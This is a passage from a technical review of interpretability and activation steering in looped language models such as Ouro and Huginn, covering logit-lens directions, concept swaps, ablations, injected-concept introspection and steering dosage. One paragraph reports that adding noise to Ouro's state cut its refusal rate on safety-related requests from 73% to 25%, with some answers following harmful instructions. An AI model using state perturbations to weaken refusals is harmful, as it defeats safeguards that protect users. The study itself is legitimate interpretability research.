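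Wang and Reid attribute the repeating maps to the shared weights, but shared weights don't guarantee repetition, because a Jacobian also depends on the state. The maps would also become alike if the states converged. Consistent with that, the similarity in Ouro peaks at 0.988 between the last two iterations. Huginn's figure of 0.9991 comes from fairly late iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Huginn achieves 95% of its total gain in accuracy at predicting the next word of a prompt by iterations 8 to 10. The figure is therefore strong evidence that late iterations repeat one another, but weak evidence about the first few.

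Convergence may also differ between the two sizes of Ouro. Over six iterations, Olszowiec and colleagues found that the last steps were less than a quarter as large as the first for 93% to 96% of tokens in Ouro-2.6B, but for only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B. Small steps don't prove that a state has settled, but given this difference, Wang and Reid's results may not hold for the smaller model.

### Similar maps with different concept directions

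Two maps with a cosine of 0.885 can still give some concepts very different directions. Suppose the map has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) in the first iteration, and rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) in the second. The cosine between the two matrices is 0.9. For a word with the output vector (0, 1), the lens direction is the second row, which is (0, 1) in the first iteration and (1, 0) in the second. The word's direction turns by 90 degrees, but the cosine between the matrices is still high because they share the large entry 3.

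If the difference between two maps were spread evenly over all words, a cosine of 0.885 would mean that each word's direction turns by about 28 degrees. In Ouro's middle layers (24 to 40), where the lens gives its clearest readings, the cosine is 0.932, or about 21 degrees. The same calculation gives 2.4 degrees for Huginn's later iterations. These are typical values at best, and a word whose direction depends on weak parts of the map could turn much further.

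Averaging creates a second gap between the maps and the concepts, because two iterations can have the same average map even if they process individual prompts differently. Ostrow and colleagues studied four open language models and found that the average Jacobian could look quite unlike that of any single prompt.

Lens directions also cover only a small part of a difference-in-means concept vector. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, recorded its state just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then rebuilt each vector from 16 lens directions. The reconstructions captured a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 with the original vector. If the same holds in Ouro, the lens directions could repeat at every iteration while most of the difference-in-means vector changed.

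### The "Italy" riddle at Ouro's boundary

A model can have similar directions at both iterations without carrying a vector from one to the other. Wang and Reid followed one concept across Ouro's iteration boundary with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The prompt does not name Italy, so the model has to infer it. In the first iteration, the lens shows only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the middle layers. In the second it shows "Italy", and the concept remains in the third and fourth.

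Wang and Reid then multiplied the state from one point by the averaged map to a later point and checked whether "Italy" was still recoverable. They had confirmed separately that the actual states at both points contained "Italy".

| From and to | Distance in layers | Cosine of mapped and actual state | Carries "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same iteration | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
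| Ouro, middle of iteration 2 to middle of iteration 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Distance alone can't explain the failure. The map across Ouro's boundary predicts the whole state better than the Qwen map does, but only the Qwen map carries the concept. In the state predicted across Ouro's boundary, the "Italy" component is about a tenth of its value in the actual state, no better than a control concept.

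Wang and Reid attribute this to loop-end supervision, which forces each iteration to turn its results into a form close to the next word before the following iteration re-encodes them. The concept therefore appears on both sides of the boundary, but as different vectors.

Ouro's states are easier to decode at the end of an iteration than in the middle, which supports this account. When Wang and Reid applied the output head directly to the states at the ends of the first three iterations, its top word matched the model's final choice for 60% to 92% of tokens. In the middle of an iteration, it matched for only 1% to 7%.

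Splitting a long map in two gives further support. For a single prompt, the Jacobian from a to c is exactly the product of the Jacobians from b to c and from a to b. This can fail for averages. If both parts multiply the state by 1 in one prompt and by −1 in another, their product is 1 in both prompts, but each part averages to zero. In Ouro, the product of two averaged maps that meet at an iteration boundary matched the direct map with a cosine of 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn. How Ouro's next iteration responds to a small change therefore seems to depend little on how the previous iteration responded in the same prompt. Concepts can still be lost between iterations, because the product can match the direct map even when neither preserves "Italy".

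The experiment could also fail if the next iteration carried a concept across perfectly but wrote it as +x in half the prompts and −x in the other half. Each prompt's own Jacobian would then transmit the concept, but the average Jacobian would be zero. The failure shows that no single linear map carries "Italy" across in a typical context, which is weaker than Wang and Reid's claim that the boundary destroys the concept's vector. Applying the riddle's own Jacobian across the boundary would help settle this. Testing more concepts would also help, because the boundary result rests on one riddle.

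The number of iterations Ouro needs depends on the question. When asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it has "Paris" as its top word by the end of the first iteration. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears at the end of the second, but the full answer settles in the middle layers only in the fourth. In another version of the currency riddle, "Italy" grows stronger in the state across the iterations, while "euro", which Ouro does not give as its answer, peaks in the second and then declines. A direction for "Italy" estimated from the first iteration would be useless here because the model has not yet identified the country.

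### Huginn's transport horizon

Wang and Reid ran Huginn for 16 iterations, numbered 0 to 15, on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and looked for "Tokyo". With the lens targeting the end of iteration 3, Tokyo ranked first in iterations 2 and 3. With later targets, it ranked first in iteration 7, in iterations 10 and 11, and in iterations 14 and 15. They applied every lens to the same forward pass, so the answer was present from iteration 2 or 3 until the end, but each lens detected it only in the last one or two iterations before its target.

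This distance of about two iterations is Huginn's transport horizon. It is a limit of the averaged map, because the state still contains the answer when a particular lens can no longer decode it. Two Huginn iterations are only eight layer executions, whereas the map in Qwen carried "Italy" across 39 layers.

The lens's limited reach can produce false trends. When the lens had only four targets, concepts seemed to build up over Huginn's iterations, because sources late in the run were closer to a target. Wang and Reid then added a target at the end of every iteration and counted how often lens directions for a set of related words appeared in a sparse reconstruction of the state. The count stayed between 31 and 44 per iteration over most of the loop, and the apparent build-up disappeared.

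Even when an answer lasts across iterations, the model's prediction may not be fixed early. Olszowiec and colleagues decoded Huginn's state after each iteration and found that only 33% of the words in its answers were final after one iteration, and that reaching 90% took 8 to 11 iterations. In Ouro, most were already final after the first. The Tokyo question may just be easy. On a version of the boot riddle, Huginn answered "Euro", and the lens showed almost no trace of Italy at any depth.

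Wang and Reid use Huginn to argue that looping itself does not destroy concepts. Huginn passes its state to the next iteration without first making it readable as the next word, and its answers last through all 16 iterations. The argument is strongest over short distances, because a lens that works over two iterations has to cross the boundary between them. The answers' persistence through all 16 is weaker evidence, because Huginn also receives the prompt again at each iteration and could be rebuilding the answers from it.

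### Cutting and swapping the input

Wang and Reid tested this by changing the encoded prompt partway through a run while leaving the current state alone. A late change should have little effect if the state stored the answer, but should make the model lose or change the answer if it kept working the answer out from the prompt.

In the first experiment, they weakened the injected input from a chosen iteration onwards. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, the model did not give its usual next word on any of the eight prompts, even when they weakened the input only for the last four iterations. At three quarters of normal strength, it still gave the usual word on seven or eight of them. They also removed the input completely from iteration 8 onwards. The median rank of the correct answer in the lens was 11 up to iteration 7, then fell to 2,749 in iteration 8 and later to about 40,000,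 which is no better than chance.

This fits recomputation, but removing the input may also have broken the model more generally. Huginn always received an encoded prompt in training, so an input of zero is unlike anything it was trained on. The swapping experiment avoids this problem because it replaces one ordinary prompt with another. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in a single word and swapped the encoding in both directions, starting at different iterations. In all 30 configurations, the model gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the swap came at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

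Huginn seems to keep recomputing its answer from the prompt and to retain earlier results for only about two iterations. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's states converge, and a converging loop should behave this way, because if a new input moves the fixed point, the state should move toward the new one.

The perfect score covers only three pairs of prompts, all of which Huginn can answer within about four iterations. A longer calculation might depend more on intermediate results stored in the state. The experiment also used complete prompts, so it doesn't show how long a single added vector lasts.

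Olszowiec and colleagues provide independent evidence from more models by adding random noise to the state at the last prompt token before the first iteration. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2, even noise 50 times as large as the state barely changed the rates of broken answers and refusals. In Ouro and LoopUS, a looped conversion of Qwen3-1.7B that receives the prompt only once, noise four times as large as the state produced broken or unrelated text. With noise twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently, but it refused 25% of safety-related requests instead of 73%. Many of its new answers misread the request, and only 12 of the 73 answers that replaced refusals followed the harmful instruction.

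The comparison favours the models with injection, because they start from random noise anyway and the experiment left their encoded prompt untouched. In Ouro, the same noise damages the only copy of the prompt at that position. The results confirm where each design stores the prompt, but only Wang and Reid's swap tests whether an answer already in the state can persist without the prompt.

Huginn can have the same concept direction at every late iteration without preserving any particular vector for long. It produces the concept from the prompt again at each iteration, and if the state has converged, it does so along the same direction. Ouro doesn't receive the prompt again at each iteration, so it has to recover the concept from the state at the end of the previous one.

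### Content outside the lens, and confounded designs

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Refusal and harmfulness, which matter more for safety than capitals and currencies, may not match any single word well either.

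Wang and Reid warn that the lens misses content that does not currently affect the next word. When they asked the models to hold lists of words in mind, the lens found on average 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen. Qwen is the largest of the three, which suggests that the counts reflect what the lens can read more than what the models store. Scoring the same lists differently roughly doubled the counts or raised them further. Gurnee and colleagues' definition also includes effects on later words, so the lens may miss less than Wang and Reid suggest, but a concept that matters only in rare contexts would still mostly cancel out in the average. When the lens finds no concept at an iteration, the concept may be absent, or it may be present but not in use.

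The cause of the boundary result is also uncertain because Wang and Reid compared only one pretrained model of each design, and Ouro and Huginn differ in much more than loop-end supervision. When Wang and Reid repeated the analysis on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which was trained further on reasoning, its maps combined at the iteration boundaries almost as well as before. The structure therefore survived the further training, but this model has the same design as Ouro, so we can't tell from it which feature is responsible.

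Training matched models would separate these causes. Huang and colleagues did this for input injection but compared only benchmark scores. A similar pair that differed only in loop-end supervision would test the central claim directly. If Wang and Reid are right, the averaged map should carry a concept like "Italy" across the boundary in the model trained without this supervision, but not in the model trained with it.

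## Adding or removing a concept while the model iterates

Each iteration of Ouro has to recover its concepts from the previous iteration's state, and Huginn keeps computing its answer from the injected prompt, so either model may reverse a change that a researcher makes to a concept partway through a run. Wang and Reid tested this by editing hidden states along lens directions in both models and in Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer.

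### Swapping one concept for another

In their main experiment, the model answers a question that depends on a country, a month, an animal or a number. Such a question might ask for the capital of France. The edit replaces the concept with another of the same kind, such as China, and succeeds if the model then answers "Beijing". If s and g are the lens directions of the old and new concepts, both of length one, the edit in its simplest form is

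h ← h − (h · s) s + (h · s) g.

This edit removes the state's component along s and adds a component of equal length along g. Wang and Reid applied it at every token position. In Ouro, they edited the middle layers of iterations 2, 3 and 4, using a separate lens for each iteration. The edit succeeded in 38% of 192 trials, close to the 42% they measured in Qwen. Editing a single iteration worked less often.

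| Iterations edited in Ouro | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| 3 only | about 30 | – | – | 29% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7% |

The swap never worked for numbers. The 95% intervals for the three single iterations overlap, so the order among them is uncertain.

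To find out why edits to one iteration fail, Wang and Reid ranked the old and new answers among all possible next words at the end of every iteration. Without an edit, the old answer typically ranks first by the end of iteration 2. When an edit at iteration 2 failed, it had taken effect at first, but later iterations undid it. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of iteration 2 but fell to 44 by the end of iteration 4, by which point the old answer was back in first place.

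An edit at iteration 4 can't be undone in this way because no iteration follows it. The edit fails because the old answer already ranks first when the iteration begins, and in the failed trials the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. When the edit covered all three iterations and succeeded, the old answer fell to a median rank of 294.

Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to a looped model must continue through every remaining iteration, but the results by category support a narrower claim. Editing three iterations instead of only iteration 2 adds 33 successes, 31 of them for months and animals. For countries, editing one iteration works about as well as editing three. The directions for different countries are well separated, with an average cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.67 for months. With the simple form of the edit, a cosine of 0.67 would leave two thirds of the old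 concept's reading in place, because the new direction lies partly along the old one.

Wang and Reid also say that later iterations recover the old concept from the raw context. In Ouro, any such context must still be in the edited state. A swap changes the state along only two directions out of 2,048, so other traces of the old concept could easily remain.

### A write that works only near the end

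In Huginn, each lens works only in the one or two iterations before its target, a stretch that Wang and Reid call a window. They edited the last three windows, which lead up to iteration 8, iteration 12 and the final output of a 16-iteration run. The swap succeeded in 13% of trials. Editing only the last window produced the same number of successes in every category, while editing only the window before it succeeded in 3% of trials.

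The concept is present in all three windows, so it may seem odd that a write works in only one of them. Suppose that each iteration keeps 30% of the state and adds 70% of a concept vector c, which the injected prompt supplies:

h ← 0.3h + 0.7c.

The state settles at c, so a researcher can read the concept at full strength at every iteration. But if the researcher adds a vector v after iteration 12, only 0.3v is left after iteration 13 and 0.008v after iteration 16. A lens that targets iteration 12 can give the right direction for changing the state at that iteration, but the change is gone by the time the model produces its output.

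Wang and Reid explain the failure differently, saying that a lens direction is a valid coordinate system only near its own target. If they are right, a better direction might still work at iteration 12. But if the edit simply fades, no vector of ordinary size would work there. Fading fits their earlier experiment with swapped prompts, in which the old answer disappeared within about two iterations.

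### Removing one direction or ten

If the swaps fail because the state holds other traces of the old concept, removing more directions should make recovery harder. Wang and Reid tested this on questions that each model had answered correctly. In the first test, they removed the lens direction of the concept the question was about. In the second, they removed ten lens directions at once, the ten that best reconstructed the state at each layer and token in an unedited run. The table shows how many answers stayed correct. "Early" means iteration 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last window in Huginn, and "last" means iteration 4 in Ouro and the last window in Huginn.

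| What was removed | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) | Qwen (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, everywhere | 30 | 17 | 26 |
| Concept direction, early only | 42 | 28 | – |
| Concept direction, last only | 32 | 17 | – |
| Direction of an unrelated word | 42 | 28 | 36 |
| Ten best directions, everywhere | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Ten best directions, early only | 6 | 27 | – |
| Ten best directions, last only | 0 | 0 | – |
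| Ten random word directions | 37 | 26 | 35 |

Removing one direction at iteration 2 of Ouro changed no answers, but removing ten changed 36 of 42. The middle of iteration 2 therefore matters for these questions, and the later iterations can repair a small loss but not a large one. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave nearly the same pattern, keeping 97% of its answers after the smaller removal and 11% after the larger one. A model may thus still use a concept at an iteration where removing a single direction has no effect.

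In Huginn, even the wide removal, which takes out ten of the most prominent directions, had almost no effect in the second-to-last window. This favours the explanation that edits fade, because such a wide removal is less likely to have missed the right direction.

Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer, so the effect of removing one direction depends on which word it belongs to. The control with ten random directions shows that losing ten dimensions isn't enough by itself to break the model. But removing random directions probably changes the state much less than removing the ten best ones, which were chosen to account for as much of the state as possible. When Massoli and colleagues matched the sizes of the changes, even the random change had a large effect at the first iteration. The ten best directions also cover whatever the lens can find in the state, including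 the answer itself. The result shows that Ouro can't rebuild all of this content, but not that any single concept occupies ten dimensions.

Removing the concept's direction from only Ouro's last iteration, iteration 4, works nearly as well as removing it from all three edited iterations. The first left 32 answers correct, and the second left 30. For the swap, however, editing three iterations worked clearly better than editing only the last one. A removal only has to damage the old answer, while a swap also has to make a new one the top answer.

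### Changing a word and reporting an injected concept

Wang and Reid ran two further tests that gave opposite results for Huginn. In the verbal-report test, they replaced a concept that the model had computed and was about to name with a different one. The new concept reached the model's top five words in 98% of trials in Huginn, 80% in Ouro and 69% in Qwen. In the introspection test, they added a concept that the model was not computing and asked it what it was thinking of. Ouro's top word was the added concept in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100, and in Qwen the highest-ranked concept reached rank 173.

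For example, the rank of the word "lightning" in Ouro improved steadily from 7,524 to 8 as the injection strength increased. In Huginn, it improved from 15,969 to 3,755 at the weakest injection and then hardly moved, ending at 3,151 at sixteen times that strength.

Huginn's success rate fell from 98% to 13% when the answer depended on the swapped concept but was a different word, and to 6% on two-step questions. Huginn also answers fewer of these questions correctly without any edit (44% and 28%), which explains part of the drop. The timing of the edit may explain more, because only edits in the last window work, and they leave the model one or two iterations to use the new concept. That is enough to change the word it is about to produce, but may be too few to work out an answer that depends on the concept.

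Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success at introspection to loop-end supervision, since Ouro is the only one of the three models trained with it. Several facts count against this as a full explanation:

- The standard transformer in the original study by Gurnee and colleagues could report injected concepts, and it had no loop-end supervision. Such training is therefore not necessary.
- Chen, Liu and Shao found that Ouro reported injected concepts mainly when the injection was in its final iteration. A concept injected there doesn't pass through any intermediate iteration end on its way to the output.
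- The two tests edit different tokens. The swap changes every token, including the one that produces the answer. The injection changes only the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention has to carry the concept to the answer, and in Huginn it has only the last few iterations to do so.

The supervision may still help, because it trains Ouro to turn intermediate states into words, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking also scores 31%, which shows that the ability survives further training but doesn't show where it came from.

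### Steering Ouro towards correct answers

The swaps replace one piece of content with another. Kirin attempted something harder, which was to make Ouro-RLTT answer correctly more often by adding a direction related to correctness. Four of the seven ways of choosing the direction used probes or averages:

- the weight vector of a probe
- the same vector rescaled to the typical size of the state's components
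- the difference in means between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score.

In the other three, a small trained network produced the vector to add. Kirin derived one network from a classifier, trained another to raise the score of the correct answer in a fixed text, and trained the third by reinforcement learning on the model's success.

None of the steering methods consistently raised success on held-out questions. The network trained by reinforcement learning increased the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks with four attempts each, it gave 23 correct answers out of 48, compared with 22 for a random direction of the same size and 21 without steering.

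These are weak negative results. Several of the comparisons used only six tasks, and the added vectors were small. Those of length one changed a typical component of the state by about 0.0003, and the rescaled one changed it by 0.016. Kirin checked that the edits reached the output and that their effect grew with strength, so the method was working, but stronger edits might have had more effect. Kirin added the vectors only at the last prompt token, mostly at layer 36, and the summary of these experiments doesn't list the iteration. Wang and Reid's results suggest that this choice matters.

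Kirin gives several possible reasons why adding a direction from which correctness can be read might not produce correct continuations. One is that the model's states might not respond along the directions that matter for success. A test of this was inconclusive at best. The direction between correct and incorrect continuations had 1.8% of its squared length within the space that Kirin's perturbations covered, compared with 1.4% for a random direction and 2.3% for directions fitted to shuffled labels. The test also relied on only eight correct continuations. The other explanations are that the loop transforms added vectors nonlinearly, that the safe strengths were too small, and that training had not connected these directions to outcomes. Kirin considers the last the most likely.

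The distinction between reading and writing directions also matters. The probe's weight vector and the difference in means were both meant to represent correctness, but they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only 0.10. There may also be no vector that could do what Kirin wanted. Replacing France with China changes which fact the model uses, but adding "this answer is correct" doesn't supply a missing step in a proof.

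Kirin also tried to create the connection by training. It added a fixed direction at layer 24 in iteration 1 while training extra weights to associate that direction with correct answers and its opposite with incorrect ones. After training, adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points (interval −3.6 to 5.0). The training was short, and iteration 1 may be a poor place to add the direction because three more iterations follow.

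### Redirecting the block through its starting state

Even when the added vector represents the right concept, its effect depends on what the block does with it. Wu and colleagues studied this in the pointer-following models whose next step they had controlled by adjusting the state before one extra iteration. The adjustment has the form

J(h) = h(D + AB) + b,

where D rescales each dimension, AB is a matrix of rank 48 and b is a constant vector. (This J is a trained map, not a Jacobian.) Ordinary steering with a fixed vector is the special case in which only b does anything. The same map acts on each token separately, so it can't look up an arrow in the prompt. The frozen block has to do that.

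Wu and colleagues copied attention patterns between runs to find out how the adjustment controls this lookup. The output of an attention head is αV, where the pattern α gives the weight of each token and V contains the information the head reads from it. Suppose the first run is at node C, and C points to D in its prompt. The second run is at node A, and in its prompt A points to B and C points to E. Copying only α from the first run to the second should make the head look up C in the second prompt and read E. Copying the whole output αV should make the model answer D.

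The results largely matched these predictions. Averaged over three models, copying the pattern produced E in 78% of cases, and copying the output produced D in 81%. Copying a pattern could also change the number of steps. Copying the two-step pattern into a run adjusted for one step raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 66%, and the reverse raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 79%. Wu and colleagues chose three models whose predictions advanced sometimes by one node and sometimes by two, so the figures may not hold for a typical model.

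They repeated the test in Ouro-2.6B with a task in ordinary language. Ten people pass a letter to one another, and the model has to say who holds it after a given number of steps. They fine-tuned Ouro on one to four steps and froze it, then trained a map on one to eight steps and applied it before iterations 2, 3 and 4. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with the map and none without it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in iteration 4 from the run with the map into the run without it, the model got 248 right. It got none right when they instead copied the values, the patterns of other heads, or the same heads' patterns from iteration 2.

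The result for iteration 2 is the most informative about how the model changes between iterations. The 16 heads have the same weights in both iterations, but the attention pattern required in iteration 4 differs from the one they use in iteration 2. A vector that steers by changing which positions these heads attend to could therefore have different effects in the two iterations, even if the concept's direction is the same in both.

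Control through the starting state weakens when the maps are applied repeatedly. In one of the pointer-following models, Wu and colleagues applied either the one-step or the two-step map before each of up to eight extra iterations.

| Extra iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step map, accuracy | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two-step map, accuracy | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

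With ten nodes, random guessing would be 10% accurate. If the one-step map failed independently 0.4% of the time, accuracy after eight iterations would still be 97%. Accuracy fell much faster than that, which suggests that each adjusted iteration leaves a state less like the ones the map was trained on. The order of the maps also matters. Applying the one-step map and then the two-step map gave 65% accuracy, while the reverse order gave 75%, although both should end at the same node.

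Training the maps for repeated use lets them work for more iterations, but still not indefinitely. In a separate set of twelve models, Wu and colleagues trained maps on iterations 1 to 16, using states from runs in which the map was already active. On graphs that formed a single cycle, accuracy was 97% at iterations 9 to 16 but 35% at 17 to 32.

What a map can select also depends on how the model was trained. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models that differed only in whether the loss covered every iteration or just the last. Supervising every iteration, with one node per iteration as the target, raised the accuracy of the one-step map from 67% to 100% but lowered that of the two-step map from 51% to 13%. These results don't settle the question about introspection, because Ouro was pretrained to predict the same next word after every iteration, while these models had to output a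 different node each time.

### Editing weights or editing activations

All the interventions along lens directions were activation edits, which change the state during a run. An activation edit can have its own strength and direction at each iteration:

h(t) ← h(t) + a(t) d(t).

Setting a(t) to zero everywhere except at t = 2 limits the edit to iteration 2. A change to the shared weights applies at every iteration, so editing one of Ouro's layers changes what that layer computes all four times it runs.

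The choice between editing activations and editing weights matters most if the concept's direction changes between iterations. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0) at iteration 2 and along (0, 1) at iteration 4. Activation edits can remove each direction at the iteration where it represents the concept. A weight edit that removes (1, 0) removes the concept at iteration 2, but at iteration 4 it leaves the concept in place and removes whatever else the model represents along (1, 0). Removing both directions from the weights removes the concept at every iteration, along with everything else in that plane.

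A smaller turn leaves part of the concept behind. If the concept's direction at some iteration differs by an angle θ from the direction the edit removes, the edit leaves a fraction sin θ of the concept vector's length. The typical angle between lens directions in Ouro's middle layers is about 21 degrees, which would leave 36%. Wang and Reid avoided this in their swaps by using a separate lens for each iteration, which a single weight edit can't do.

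An edit that acts at every iteration can be an advantage where the direction is constant. It continues through all remaining iterations, as the swaps of months and animals in Ouro required, and needs no extra code when the model runs. But its effects build up like those of a repeated write, so an edit that looks mild after one iteration may be strong after four. The extra weights that Kirin trained show a possible drawback. They were active in all four iterations, although the direction they were meant to respond to was present only in iteration 1, and the model's accuracy without the direction fell by 9.4 percentage points. A control version trained with shuffled signs lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so most of the damage probably came from the training itself.

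Removing a direction from the weights may not keep it out of the state either. Ouro normalises its state between iterations, and normalisation steps usually multiply each dimension by its own learned factor. For example, the state (1, −1) has no component along (1, 1), but factors of 2 and 1 turn it into (2, −1), which has one. In Huginn, the direction can also enter through the random starting state and the matrix that injects the prompt.

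A weight edit can be limited to some iterations if the states differ enough between them. Adding the matrix v kᵀ to a layer's weights adds (k · x) v to its output, where x is the layer's input. If k · x is large in the first iteration and close to zero afterwards, the edit acts almost only in the first. This might be possible in Ouro, whose first iteration starts from raw token embeddings. It can't separate Huginn's late iterations from one another once the state has settled, because x is then the same in each. Huginn's prelude and coda are outside the loop, so an edit to either one changes a computation that runs only once.

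## Steering when the number of iterations varies

Wang and Reid knew in advance that Ouro would run for four iterations and Huginn for 16, so they could choose which iterations to edit. In practice, the number of iterations can change from one run, prompt or token to the next. A steering method then needs a rule for handling iterations that may not run.

### What determines the depth

Most simply, the user sets the depth, and every token gets the same number of iterations. A stopping rule can instead choose one depth for a whole input. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) used Ouro's exit gate this way, reading it once at the last token of each question. A rule can also choose a depth for each token, as Ouro's gate was designed to do. Finally, the model can iterate until its state or prediction stops changing. Huginn's version of this rule stops when the KL divergence between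 the next-token predictions of successive iterations falls below 0.0005.

Ouro's gate computes an exit probability from the state at the end of each iteration,

λ(t) = σ(g · h(t) + b),

where g and b are trained weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of leaving at iteration t is λ(t) times the probability of not having left earlier, and the last iteration takes whatever remains. The token leaves at the first iteration where the running total reaches a threshold q. Suppose the probabilities of leaving at the four iterations are 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. The running total is 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1, so the token leaves after iteration 3 if q is 0.5 and after iteration 4 if q is 0.6.

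Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the model. They then froze the model and trained the gate alone to predict whether another iteration would lower the prediction loss.

Pagadala found that the released code runs every iteration for every token and uses the gate only to choose which iteration's state goes to the output head, so it saves no computation. A vector added in iteration 4 doesn't affect a prediction that comes from iteration 3, because information passes only from earlier iterations to later ones.

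In practice, Ouro's depth varies less than its design suggests. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) found that most tokens exit at iteration 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and that most exit at the same iteration as the token before them. The paper attributes this to a training penalty that pushes each token's exit probabilities to spread over all four iterations, however easy the token is. Applying the penalty to the exit probabilities averaged over a batch instead produced more varied depths in small models trained from scratch. If later models adopt this change, steering will have to handle more variation in depth than it does in Ouro.

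Huginn was trained with random depths, and its depth already varies more than Ouro's. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that Huginn, using a convergence rule, exits over a wider range of iterations than Ouro does using its gate.

### Three ways to index a steering vector

Suppose a researcher fits one vector per iteration in a 16-iteration Huginn run and wants to use them in a 32-iteration run. One option is to match iterations by their distance from the start, which puts the vector from iteration 12 at iteration 12 and leaves iterations 17 to 32 without a vector. If the researcher matches them by distance from the end instead, the same vector goes to iteration 28, since both positions are four iterations before the end. The third option is to use one vector at every iteration.

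The results from Ouro's first iteration support counting iterations from the start, at least to treat the first one separately. When Kirin moved probes trained on the first iteration to iteration 4, they did worse than probes trained on iteration 4, and in the boot riddle "Italy" appeared only in the second iteration. Neither result shows that iterations 2, 3 and 4 need separate vectors.

Kirin's probes transferred across those iterations without measurable loss, which is a reason to use a single vector per layer. Convergence is a similar reason to do so in Huginn's late iterations. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) add an argument for writes close to the output head in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*. The layers that end each iteration also produce the final output, so states at iteration boundaries should suit the head whichever iteration comes last. They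 tested this in small models with 16 layer executions. After the first of two iterations, about 65% of tokens in a looped model had an output distribution close to the final one, compared with about 30% at the same depth in an unlooped model of the same type.

Steering inside the block also calls for caution in these models, because different neurons may process a token in each iteration. Each layer has eight small MLPs, called experts, and uses two per token. In seven of the eight layers, between 25% and 53% of tokens used two entirely different experts in the second iteration than in the first. The argument that a concept must keep activating the same neurons is therefore much weaker for such models.

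The evidence for counting from the exit comes mainly from interventions. Concept swaps in Huginn worked only in the last window, and Ouro could output the name of an injected concept mainly when it was injected in the final iteration. But these results concern when to add a vector, and the right vector may be the same across iterations. A researcher could use one direction for all iterations after the first and count from the exit only to decide when to add it.

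Counting iterations back from the exit requires knowing the exit in advance. This is easy if the user sets the depth. Under a stopping rule, the researcher could record the exits in an unsteered run and reuse them, although the steered run might have stopped elsewhere. The researcher could also save the state before each iteration, wait for the rule to fire, and repeat the last iteration with the vector added. This takes one extra iteration, and the researcher has to ignore the rule the second time. The simplest solution is to add the vector at every iteration, which always includes the last one, but the total effect then depends on how many iterations there are.

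### The dose problem

Suppose a write keeps a fraction p of its size from one iteration to the next and doesn't turn. If a researcher adds a vector of length 1 at each of r iterations, the total just after the last write is

1 + p + p² + … + p^(r−1) = (1 − p^r)/(1 − p).

| Fraction kept, p | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.95 | 4.16 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
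| 0.95 | 3.71 | 6.73 | 11.20 | 16.13 |

If p is 0.5, the dose after four iterations is within 7% of its limit, so more iterations add little. If p is 0.95, a strength tuned at four iterations is more than four times too high at 32 iterations.

These numbers are calculated from a model of the write, not measured. A real block can rotate the vector, treat large and small writes differently, or keep more of one concept than another. When prompts were swapped in Huginn, the old answer faded within about two iterations, which suggests a low p, but that experiment tracked the rank of an answer rather than the size of a vector.

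To estimate p, one can run the same text twice with the same starting noise and number of iterations, adding the vector at a single iteration in only one of the runs. The difference between the two states, at the same layer and token, shows what remains of the added vector after each iteration. If its length goes from 1 to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.18, the successive ratios are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55, and p is about 0.55. Measuring the component along the original vector is also useful, because the difference can keep its length but turn so far that this component vanishes. Repeating the test with several strengths, starting iterations and prompts shows whether one value of p is good enough. Adding the vector at every iteration then tests the formula directly.

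With an estimate of p, a researcher can make the dose independent of depth. The first write has strength 1, and every later one has strength 1 − p. The total after each write is then p × 1 + (1 − p) = 1, however many iterations the model runs. But the method is sensitive to errors in p. If the true value is 0.95 and the researcher uses 0.9, each later write is twice as large as it should be and the total climbs towards 2.

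A method that doesn't need p is to set the state's component along a unit vector d to a chosen value c at every iteration:

h ← h + (c − h · d) d.

The reading along d is then c after every write, regardless of depth. This controls only the reading, which may not determine how strongly later layers respond. If the component normally changes between iterations, a constant c will also be a stronger intervention at some iterations than at others.

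### A vector fitted at another depth

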